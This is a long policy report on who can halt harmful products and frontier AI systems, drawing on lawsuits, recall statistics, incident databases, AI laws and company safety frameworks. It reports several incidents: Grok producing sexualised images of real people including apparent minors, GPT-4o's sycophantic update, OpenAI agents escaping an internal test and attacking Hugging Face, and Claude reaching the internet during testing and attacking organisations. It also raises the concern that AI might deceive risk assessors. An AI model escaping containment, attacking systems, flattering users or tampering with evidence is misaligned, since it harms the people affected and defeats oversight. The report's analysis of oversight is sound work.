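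The settlement with 47 states was much larger, equal to more than a quarter of Meta's annual profit. Meta agreed to a "hard cap" on children's daily use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, stronger age checks and limits on "like" counts, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Tennessee, which had relied heavily on internal documents in its own state court trial, also settled that month.

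The remedies are partial halts. They limit how long children may use Instagram and which features reach them, but no court took it out of use. The states filed the federal case in 2023, and Meta agreed to those limits almost three years later, which is quick for a lawsuit but would be a long wait for an emergency stop.

### What leaks and discovery can prove

Documents from lawsuits are good evidence of who received a warning, when, and who made the decision. Stewart's emails establish all three for the filters. Such documents are much weaker evidence of how a company usually behaves, because the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which ones to show. The lawyers have no reason to present the safety proposals that Zuckerberg accepted, and nobody outside Meta can count those.

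Conflicting accounts of Mosseri's position show why a single extract can mislead. Documents unsealed in 2023 listed him among the executives who supported disabling the filters, according to WinBuzzer (2023), but emails shown to the Los Angeles jury indicate that he sided with Zuckerberg in favour of lifting the ban. He may have changed his mind between November 2019 and April 2020, or the two sets of documents may describe different proposals. A public inquiry could ask him which explanation is right and then search the remaining emails.

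Trials do let the company respond, and both sides can question witnesses. But the Oakland case settled before Zuckerberg's expected testimony, and settlements generally leave disputed facts undecided. Jurors also decide only the questions put to them. In New Mexico, they found that Meta had harmed children and misled the public, which does not establish how much harm any one feature did. An executive's worried email can't establish how a surgery filter affects a teenager either, because that requires research.

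Leaked documents have a different bias, because Haugen could copy only what her account could open, and she chose what to take. Stepanov's description of her meeting with Zuckerberg is a subordinate's note of what he said, and no lawyer has tested it in court. It is still useful because she wrote it for colleagues who had to act on it, well before anyone planned to publish it.

### Grok on X

In the first days of January 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A prompt such as "put her in a bikini" was enough. AI Forensics, a non-profit, collected 20,000 Grok images in a week and reported on 5 January that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2%, or about 400, showed people who appeared to be under 18, according to The AI Track's *X Moves to Block Grok*.

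| Date in January 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | X | Warned that it would punish users who prompted illegal images |
| By 9 January | X | Stopped non-paying users from generating images in replies to posts |
| 9 January | Three US senators | Asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
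| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
| Hours later | X | Stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too |
| During the month | Apple | Rejected an update to the Grok app and threatened to remove the app |

X's first restriction came before any government had blocked Grok. Paying subscribers could still make the images afterward, as could anyone using the Grok tab or the separate Grok app, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026).

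Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Their orders cut off access in those countries but did not change what Grok would produce for users elsewhere, including images of Indonesian or Malaysian women.

X announced its broader restriction four days after Indonesia's block and hours after California opened its investigation, Storyboard18 reported. X is unlikely to have built and tested the change in a few hours, so it had probably begun the work under the earlier pressure, before California opened its investigation. Nobody has published the internal messages that would settle this.

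Apple provides the clearest link between an outside act and a change to the product. In a letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained, Apple said it had found both X and Grok in breach of its rules. xAI submitted a revised Grok app, but Apple rejected it and warned that it might remove the app without further changes. Apple approved a later version, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple had a reason to look firm because the senators had accused it of turning a blind eye, but its account of the sequence is specific.

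Apple's power came from its contract with developers, and it used that power in private, without having to prove that xAI had broken any law or wait for a court. However, it could act only against Grok's iPhone app, not its website. Few products depend so heavily on another company for distribution, and Apple is not accountable to voters for which apps it removes.

Regulators had stronger formal powers, but these worked more slowly. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Musk said the UK government wanted "any excuse for censorship". The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. That order could not change the service, but it preserves the kind of evidence the public has lacked in most platform cases.

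X and xAI could have restricted Grok for everyone at any time because they ran it on their own computers. They restricted it nine days after the AI Forensics report, compared with about six years for Facebook's bans in Myanmar. But the restriction was incomplete. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its own investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

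## Counts across many cases: recalls, cancelled public systems and AI incidents

Measuring how often people use a power to halt in time requires counts that include cases nobody investigated. Regulators and academics have compiled such counts for car recalls, cancelled government algorithms and AI incidents, but each count omits a different kind of case.

### Car recalls

US carmakers must report every safety recall to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, so its records include thousands of routine halts. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) sorts recalls of vehicles, tyres, child seats and other equipment by whether the agency influenced them.

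| Years | Recalls | Influenced by NHTSA | Share of recalls | Share of recalled vehicles and parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 3,321 | 919 | 28% | 51% |
| 2010–2014 | 3,617 | 777 | 21% | 34% |
| 2015–2019 | 4,894 | 387 | 8% | 58% |
| 2020–2024 | 5,099 | 218 | 4% | 28% |
| 2025 | 997 | 123 | 12% | 50% |

Over the whole period, NHTSA influenced about one recall in seven, and makers began the rest without its influence. But the recalls it influenced averaged about 140,000 vehicles or parts, against 27,000 for the others. A large recall costs more, which gives a maker more reason to wait for outside pressure. Large fleets also generate more complaints, so NHTSA is more likely to notice their faults, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

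From 2005–2009 to 2020–2024, recalls that NHTSA did not influence doubled to about 976 a year, while those it influenced fell from 184 a year to 44. Manufacturers may have become more willing to act, or the agency may have pressed them less.

Recalls that NHTSA did not influence can still be late. GM's first ignition switch recall presumably counts as one of these, because the agency had twice declined to investigate the switch. GM issued it nine years after opening its file, and only because a bereaved family's investigator had found the altered part. The label "voluntary" is also unreliable. Most recalls carry it, although many follow an NHTSA investigation, according to Edmunds, a car-buying guide.

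The agency's timing data have a similar gap. From 2021 to 2025, makers had a final repair ready within two months in 79% of vehicle recalls, but NHTSA counts from the date the maker reports the defect. That measure would exclude GM's nine years and any defect that a maker never reported. Recalls also leave some faulty cars unrepaired. For recalls issued between 2014 and 2024, the average share of vehicles repaired ranged from 62% to 73%, depending on the year.

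NHTSA can order a recall but almost never does. On 29 April 2026 it ordered one for Chinese-made air bag inflators that had allegedly killed and injured drivers by exploding in crashes. This was the agency's first such order in decades, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. It came about three years after the first reports of deaths and injuries. An earlier attempt to force a recall took even longer. In *United States v. General Motors Corp*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 1987, the government asked a judge to make GM recall all its 1980 X-cars, which GM denied were defective. The trial opened in March 1984, and the cars were about seven years old by the time of the ruling.

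The FDA has ordered food recalls just as sparingly. It gained the power to do so in January 2011, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015). It issued its first order on 3 April 2018, according to *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order, Exercising FSMA Authority Over Food Products* (Kaur and Ellison, 2018). The order covered products containing kratom, a herbal supplement, after some tested positive for salmonella. The FDA had repeatedly asked the company, Triangle Pharmanaturals, to recall them itself, according to Fortune (2018).

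HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018) reports that FDA officials had expected to issue few recall orders because the threat of one can work as well as the order itself. Counting orders misses the recalls that companies make under threat, so it is a poor guide to a regulator's power. The number of recalls that NHTSA influenced, 2,424 since 2005, is a better guide.

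### Cancelled public systems

Few governments keep a register of the algorithms they use, so researchers have to find the cancelled ones themselves. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab asked experts for examples and searched press reports and official documents. By September 2020 they had found 61 systems that had been paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 31 were stopped after going into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. The researchers treated these as pre-emptive, although some police forces may already have tried the technology.

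| Factor in the decision | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
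| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

Most cancellations had more than one factor, 2.4 on average, so the counts can't show which was decisive. Campaigners and journalists appear often, but they had no authority to cancel a system and had to persuade someone who did. The figure for legal action overstates judges' role, because nine of the 19 cases involved city council bans. That leaves about ten in which someone sued or complained formally.

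Public sources can also credit the wrong person with a halt. Redden and colleagues wrote that legal challenges eventually stopped the benefit fraud systems in Australia and the United States. This fits Robodebt, where two claimants' lawsuits forced the government to answer the legal question. It fits Michigan's MiDAS less well because, by the director's account, staff warnings prompted the switch-off before any judge had ruled. Lawsuits are public once filed, but staff warnings may surface only years later in testimony.

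*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms in several countries. In 24 of them, the system was abandoned in at least one place, usually by the organisation that built or used it. Few of these organisations explained why. Halts by courts and regulators took much longer, often years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on expert advice, to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' home care. By contrast, Oregon decided to drop a tool for predicting child mistreatment two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it, though its pilot had been running for four years.

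Johnson and colleagues studied only systems that people had called harmful and that had enough public documents to build a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new themes. The 24 abandoned systems in their sample are therefore not evidence that campaigns succeed 60% of the time.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public repository of 2,109 AI controversies and found 91 abandoned systems, or about 4%. Of those, 77 had already been in use, and ethical concerns had contributed to the decision in 81. They also asked practitioners about projects their own organisations had dropped, and 28 people described 12 such projects, only one of which had reached deployment. Practitioners mostly blamed poor data, weak performance or cost. Most reported no set process for deciding whether to build a system.

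The same people described five projects that their organisations had continued but, in their view, should have dropped. A sample of 28 volunteers recruited through professional networks can't establish how common any of this is, but their accounts do show that organisations halt AI projects for ordinary reasons that never reach the press.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

The widest count of AI halts comes from Perez, who worked from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight reports, then answered three questions:

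1. Was AI central to the harm? This removed 187 incidents and left 1,213.
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Could anything have stopped it, and if the means did not exist, was the missing piece technology or legal authority?

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
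| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order by a regulator or another part of government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

A built-in switch was the least common means of stopping a system, though lawmakers often have one in mind when they write about stopping AI. Systems that acted with little supervision were stopped more often (32%) than tools that only returned an output (18%). Perez is cautious about this difference because the models' ratings of how autonomous a system was often differed.

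The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, which is less impressive than it sounds. If two coders each answered "no stop" 80% of the time at random, they would both give that answer in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of incidents. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when the models agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and only 0.32 for whether a stop was feasible, a question on which the models gave the same answer 60% of the time. In a last trial before the main run, the score for what stopped the system was 0.77.

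Where the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases himself and settled the rest with rules he had set in advance. He also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The finding that most systems were not stopped still holds among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% of which had no stop.

The definition of a stop is a bigger source of uncertainty. Perez does not count a withdrawal that follows a completed harm, so he records no stop for a shopping mall that docked its security robots days after one ran into a child. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and it is hard to see how the two cases differ. Chappidi and Singh used the same suspension as an example of a system that was not really abandoned, because Uber carried on in Pittsburgh. These differing definitions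 help explain why he found that 20% of systems were stopped and they found that 4% were abandoned, although they also used a different database.

### Was the power missing or unused?

For the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez asked whether one had been available, meaning that someone could have pressed a switch or used a legal power. In 340 (35%), a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632 (65%), a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126) was missing. He found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

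The inquiries suggest that the FAA, GM, Australian ministers, the Dutch benefits department and the Post Office all had the power to stop what they were doing or overseeing, but did not use it for months or years.

Some of the conflict comes from comparing different sets of cases. The 737 MAX and Robodebt are in the database, but Perez counts them as stopped, so they are not among the 972. With the stopped cases included, a usable power existed in 580 of the 1,213 incidents, or 48%. His coding also ignores how long a halt took, so nearly five years of disregarded warnings about Robodebt count the same as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts in 2016. He lists Robodebt as a court-ordered stop, although the minister announced the halt before the court made its order.

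The meaning of "available" accounts for more of the difference. If a company can switch off its own system but has no legal duty to do so, one coder may call the stop available because the company could act, while another may call it missing because nobody could make the company act. The two models disagreed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez classed the stop as available, which worked against his own argument that authority is usually missing.

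For AI-generated material spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, he did the reverse and instructed the models to record a missing legal power. He reasoned that the main things missing were a duty to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Treating these cases differently can reverse the headline result.

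| How to treat the disputed cases | Power missing | Power available but unused |
|---|---|---|
| As Perez coded them | 632 (65%) | 340 (35%) |
| Count as available the 78 disputed cases that the content rule settled | 554 (57%) | 418 (43%) |
| Count the power as missing only where both models said so | 469 (48%) | 503 (52%) |
| Count as available every case where Claude cited the content rule | 301 (31%) | 671 (69%) |

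The claim in the last row is too strong. A platform can delete a deepfake from its own site, but nobody can delete every copy, so for many of these harms no single actor had the power to end them. But the 65% figure doesn't show that authority over AI is usually missing. Perez accepts that the split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on the content rule, and in his own breakdown the gaps were mostly technical for systems that act in the world. They were technical in 30 of 35 cases involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, and in 51 of 64 involving physical harm.

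Inquiries also select for cases in which someone had the power to halt the system, because an inquiry needs an organisation to question. That organisation usually ran, licensed or sold the system, and nearly always had some power to stop it. Few governments would set up an inquiry into one anonymous deepfake, and there would be little to ask if they did. The database, by contrast, contains many cases in which control was scattered. A frontier model hosted by its developer resembles the inquiry cases, since one company can switch it off, while a model with published weights is closer to the deepfake.

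Inquiries and incident databases both tend to miss halts that leave no record, so these halts can't explain the disagreement. They do affect the finding that 80% of harmful systems were never stopped, because, as Perez notes, a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be reported. Judging by the recall figures, there may be many such halts. Makers began 874 recalls in 2025 without NHTSA's influence, and hardly any recall leads to an inquiry. Most of the dropped projects that practitioners described to Chappidi and Singh ended before deployment, so they would be unlikely to appear in an incident database either.

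Unreported harms bias the figure in the other direction. MiDAS issued wrong fraud findings for months before most of the people it accused could tell what had happened, and other systems may still be running because nobody has traced the damage to them. The true share of harmful AI systems that someone stops could be well above or well below 20%.

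## Laws and company rules: who may halt a frontier AI release

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it at any time. Whether anyone else can force a withdrawal depends on three kinds of rule. A *public power* lets an official order a halt. A *private duty* requires a company to halt in certain circumstances. A *voluntary promise* is a company's commitment to stop, which outsiders usually cannot enforce.

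Perez searched 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding rules on halting in only seven: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and a California law on labelling AI-generated content. The count understates how common such rules are, because 13 of the 40 are US state laws on companion chatbots and another 12 are international agreements, technical standards and company policies, which seldom bind anyone. Seven of the remaining 15 contain a binding rule. But most of the seven concern a particular service or use, and Perez found only one provision that applies to the underlying general-purpose model, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act.

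### The European Commission

Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission, the EU's executive, may request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for ignoring the request at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover above €500 million that earns most of its revenue from one model would lose far more by withdrawing the model than by paying a single 3% fine, so the fine alone may not make it comply.

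In July 2026 the European Commission adopted a stronger power, which Perez does not list. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a *prima facie* infringement, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Of the laws discussed here, this comes closest to a power to block a frontier release.

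The second condition, that there be an infringement, could prevent the Commission from using the power when a halt is most needed. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing and FAA staff each concluded that the company had broken no rule, so a regulator that could act only on an infringement could not have used their findings to ground the aircraft. A company could also dispute the Commission's authority. The AI Act required the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and the company could argue that barring a model from the market goes beyond that.

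The Commission is better placed to learn about a model than the FAA was to learn about MCAS. It may demand documents and test the model itself. It may ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the weights and the computers that host them, and may require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's testers were doing. It can appoint outside experts, after considering whether they have had contracts with the company or its rivals in the previous 12 months. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information, which would have covered an omission like Cruise's. These advantages depend on the Commission having staff who can use the access.

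National governments nominate the commissioners who hold this power and the European Parliament approves them, so AI companies have no say in the choice. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has held its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and their first test concerns internal testing, not a release. The inquiry, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October, covers the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents and another episode in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews' account, reports that the AI Office, the part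 of the Commission that supervises these models, had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and demanded more.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Even if they are right, the most likely penalty is a fine. The halting measures in Article 93 concern a model's availability on the market, so they would not directly stop a company from running a dangerous test.

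The Act also relies on companies to halt their own releases. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to withhold, restrict or withdraw a model unless they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Act's better-known requirement for a "stop" button applies to high-risk systems, and gives the button to overseers chosen by the organisation using the system, not to a public authority.

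### China, Korea and Vietnam

Governments in Asia have more explicit powers to stop an AI service, but they drafted them for systems already in use.

| Who may order a halt | When | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese regulators | A provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious | The service |
| The head of any central government agency in Korea | People face imminent harm to life or body | The system's operation |
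| Korea's science minister | An investigation finds that a company has broken its safety duties | The violation, which may mean the company has to stop providing the system |
| Vietnamese state agencies | A serious incident has occurred and a halt is necessary | The system's operation, or its presence on the market |

Korea's emergency power has the most useful trigger, because an official can use it without proving that anyone broke a rule. A company must obey unless it has "good cause" to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that developers build a way to shut their systems down, so an official could demand an emergency shutdown from a company that never had to prepare for one. Every agency head also holds the power, and no dedicated office supports them. Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, and the Dutch benefits scandal, in which each institution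 left the decision to another, supports that doubt.

China's regulators usually have to try lesser measures before they halt an AI service. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, they start with warnings and orders to correct a problem, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Since July 2026, companies that offer human-like chatbots in China must also limit functions or stop the service if they discover a major security threat, and keep the records. Both sets of rules are mainly about controlling information. The technical document that officials use to assess services at registration does not require that anyone be able to halt the model.

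Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to combining a government power to halt AI systems with a duty on developers to act. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a halt. The notice reaches officials only after something has gone wrong. None of these three governments controls the main American developers, so each could probably do little more than remove a foreign model from its own market, as Indonesia did with Grok.

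### The United States

No federal statute gives an official the power to halt an AI model as such. Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 directed officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order divides security tasks among several senior officials without naming a lead.

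In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia endorsed four layers of checks on each company: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains nothing about halting a model. The outside auditor might find a danger, but the company would decide what to do about it.

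The government can use powers from other fields to halt a release. The Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, though it never published the directive or stated its legal basis. A company cannot know in advance what evidence would lead to such an order or who would review it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was open, fair and based on technical facts.

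The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to restrict or shut down an AI system after the kinds of incident defined in the bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Developers would have to be able to stop a model answering requests, cut off users, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. They would also have to preserve the model's weights and records. The bill would therefore help to end a harm that had begun, but would not let the Secretary block a model's release because of alarming test results. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it.

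State laws in force or about to take effect deal mostly with information. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires them to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits.

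In California and New York, a reportable incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If people face imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez found that neither state gives the recipient power to interrupt the model or instructions on what to do with the report. Australia's Ombudsman was in much the same position with Robodebt. The one California law among Perez's seven, SB 942, does require a halt, but for an unrelated reason. A developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

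### OpenAI's safety committee

Because governments have so little power over releases, the developer usually decides. OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At that time, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose releases it was meant to examine.

That September the board made the committee independent of management and appointed Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to chair it. Altman left the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

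In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened Kolter's oversight by making it a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which formally controls the business, and may attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board, though he is not a member. The agreements also commit OpenAI to putting safety ahead of financial considerations in decisions about safety and security.

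Kolter's own description makes the extent of the committee's power less clear. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that the four members could halt the release of systems they found unsafe, but Kolter spoke of being able to "request delays". If managers could refuse such a request, the committee would need the full board's support to stop a release. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held back a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee never needed to object or objected and was overruled.

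Another weakness is that the committee, unlike Merck's trial monitors, relies on the company for its evidence. OpenAI's managers brief it on the safety tests for each major release. It also hears regularly from the company's safety and security staff, which gives it some chance of learning about a disagreement.

OpenAI's history shows how quickly a board can lose a formal power. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, as they were entitled to do, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Adam D'Angelo, who stayed, joined the safety committee the following year.

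The directors formally controlled the company, but the employees and Microsoft could have moved most of its value elsewhere. Delaying a model for a few weeks is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so the committee might meet little resistance. But a long delay to an important model would cost the same employees and investors a great deal of money. Under the 2025 agreements, two state officials now have a stake in whether OpenAI respects the committee's decisions, an advantage the 2023 directors lacked.

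### Promises to pause

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have voluntary safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. Anthropic's current policy, of July 2026, describes three scenarios for what its competitors might be doing, and in two of them the company promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Google DeepMind's framework, of April 2026, provides for withholding a model from outside users if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Neither framework has rules for stopping a model already in use. OpenAI promises in its framework to halt further development if a model reaches the company's "Critical" level of capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

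Perez lists "no one" as holding binding authority to halt under all three frameworks. In practice the decision belongs to people the company appoints, who may also be responsible for its revenue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 and found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Most companies said they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate".

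Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so workable examples already exist for much of what the frameworks lack. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Most companies scored zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, while Anthropic scored 75% for describing a similar post in detail. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

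These grades don't measure how safely companies behave, and a company with a vague framework might still pause when it should. But vague wording makes a broken promise harder to identify. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since the grading.

The wording also has legal consequences in California, where a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into something like a legal duty, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that carried on past a stated threshold could break the law if it had promised to pause there, but not if it had promised only to consider pausing and did so. The law therefore gives developers a reason to avoid precise commitments, even though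 those would make it most useful.

Promises that depend on competitors have another weakness. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judged their own risks relative to what rivals had already released, and the researchers warned that this could lower standards across the industry. A company can reasonably argue that stopping alone achieves little if others release equally dangerous models, but if every company reasons this way, none will stop first.

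Whoever makes the decision may also come to depend on evidence produced by AI. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI can automate research and development, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and might be able to deceive and to obscure evidence. It recommends that these analyses meet "very high evidentiary standards". Perez objects that a high standard is a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, the superior knows that her subordinate might have different aims. An executive deciding whether to release an AI model might not know this about the model, and could be relying on that same model to find out.

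## Disclosures and press reports: who has halted frontier AI models

Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI withdrew an update to one model, slowed the development of another, paused training twice and cancelled a release. The US government caused two more halts in June 2026, and in July Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems. No public inquiry has reported on any of these events, so the evidence comes from company announcements, journalists and one short outside investigation.

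### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it agree with users and flatter them too readily. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But automated evaluations and trials with a small share of users looked good, and OpenAI went ahead. None of its pre-launch tests measured flattery. In a post-mortem the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that launching the update had been the wrong decision.

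Complaints came in over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. The switch took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable. Even a developer that runs a model on its own computers may therefore need a day to carry out a halt it has ordered.

The testers noticed the problem but could not block the launch, and those who could gave more weight to the measurements than to the testers' impressions. Cruise's leaders had reasoned similarly when their engineers asked about grounding the fleet. OpenAI later promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

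### Two halts by the US government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department, citing national-security authorities, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic employees. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic could not single out foreign nationals among its users, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

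The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

The objection about harm resembles the FAA's position in March 2019, when it wanted evidence of danger before grounding the 737 MAX. This objection is weak for a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, because an attack may surface months later and be hard to trace to a particular model. The objection about comparable models is stronger, because withdrawing one product protects few people if rivals offer the same ability, although every developer could use that argument in turn. The government could have answered both objections with evidence, but it never published even the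 order, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Anthropic restored access on 30 June and relaunched Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The condition for restarting was a filter against the demonstrated bypass. It was quick to meet but narrow, because blocking one bypass is poor evidence that no others exist.

By 26 June the administration had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 over cybersecurity concerns, this time without issuing an order. OpenAI complied under protest and released the model to the public by 9 July. According to Perez, the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first signed with a federal AI safety institute in August 2024. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic's two models, which probably mattered more than the agreements did.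 FDA officials had similarly expected that once they had the power to order food recalls, the threat of an order would often be enough.

The government's request, made on cybersecurity grounds, delayed only the public release of GPT-5.6 and left OpenAI free to keep testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. That same month, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more advanced, unreleased model escaped an internal OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

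### Outsiders who stopped what reached them

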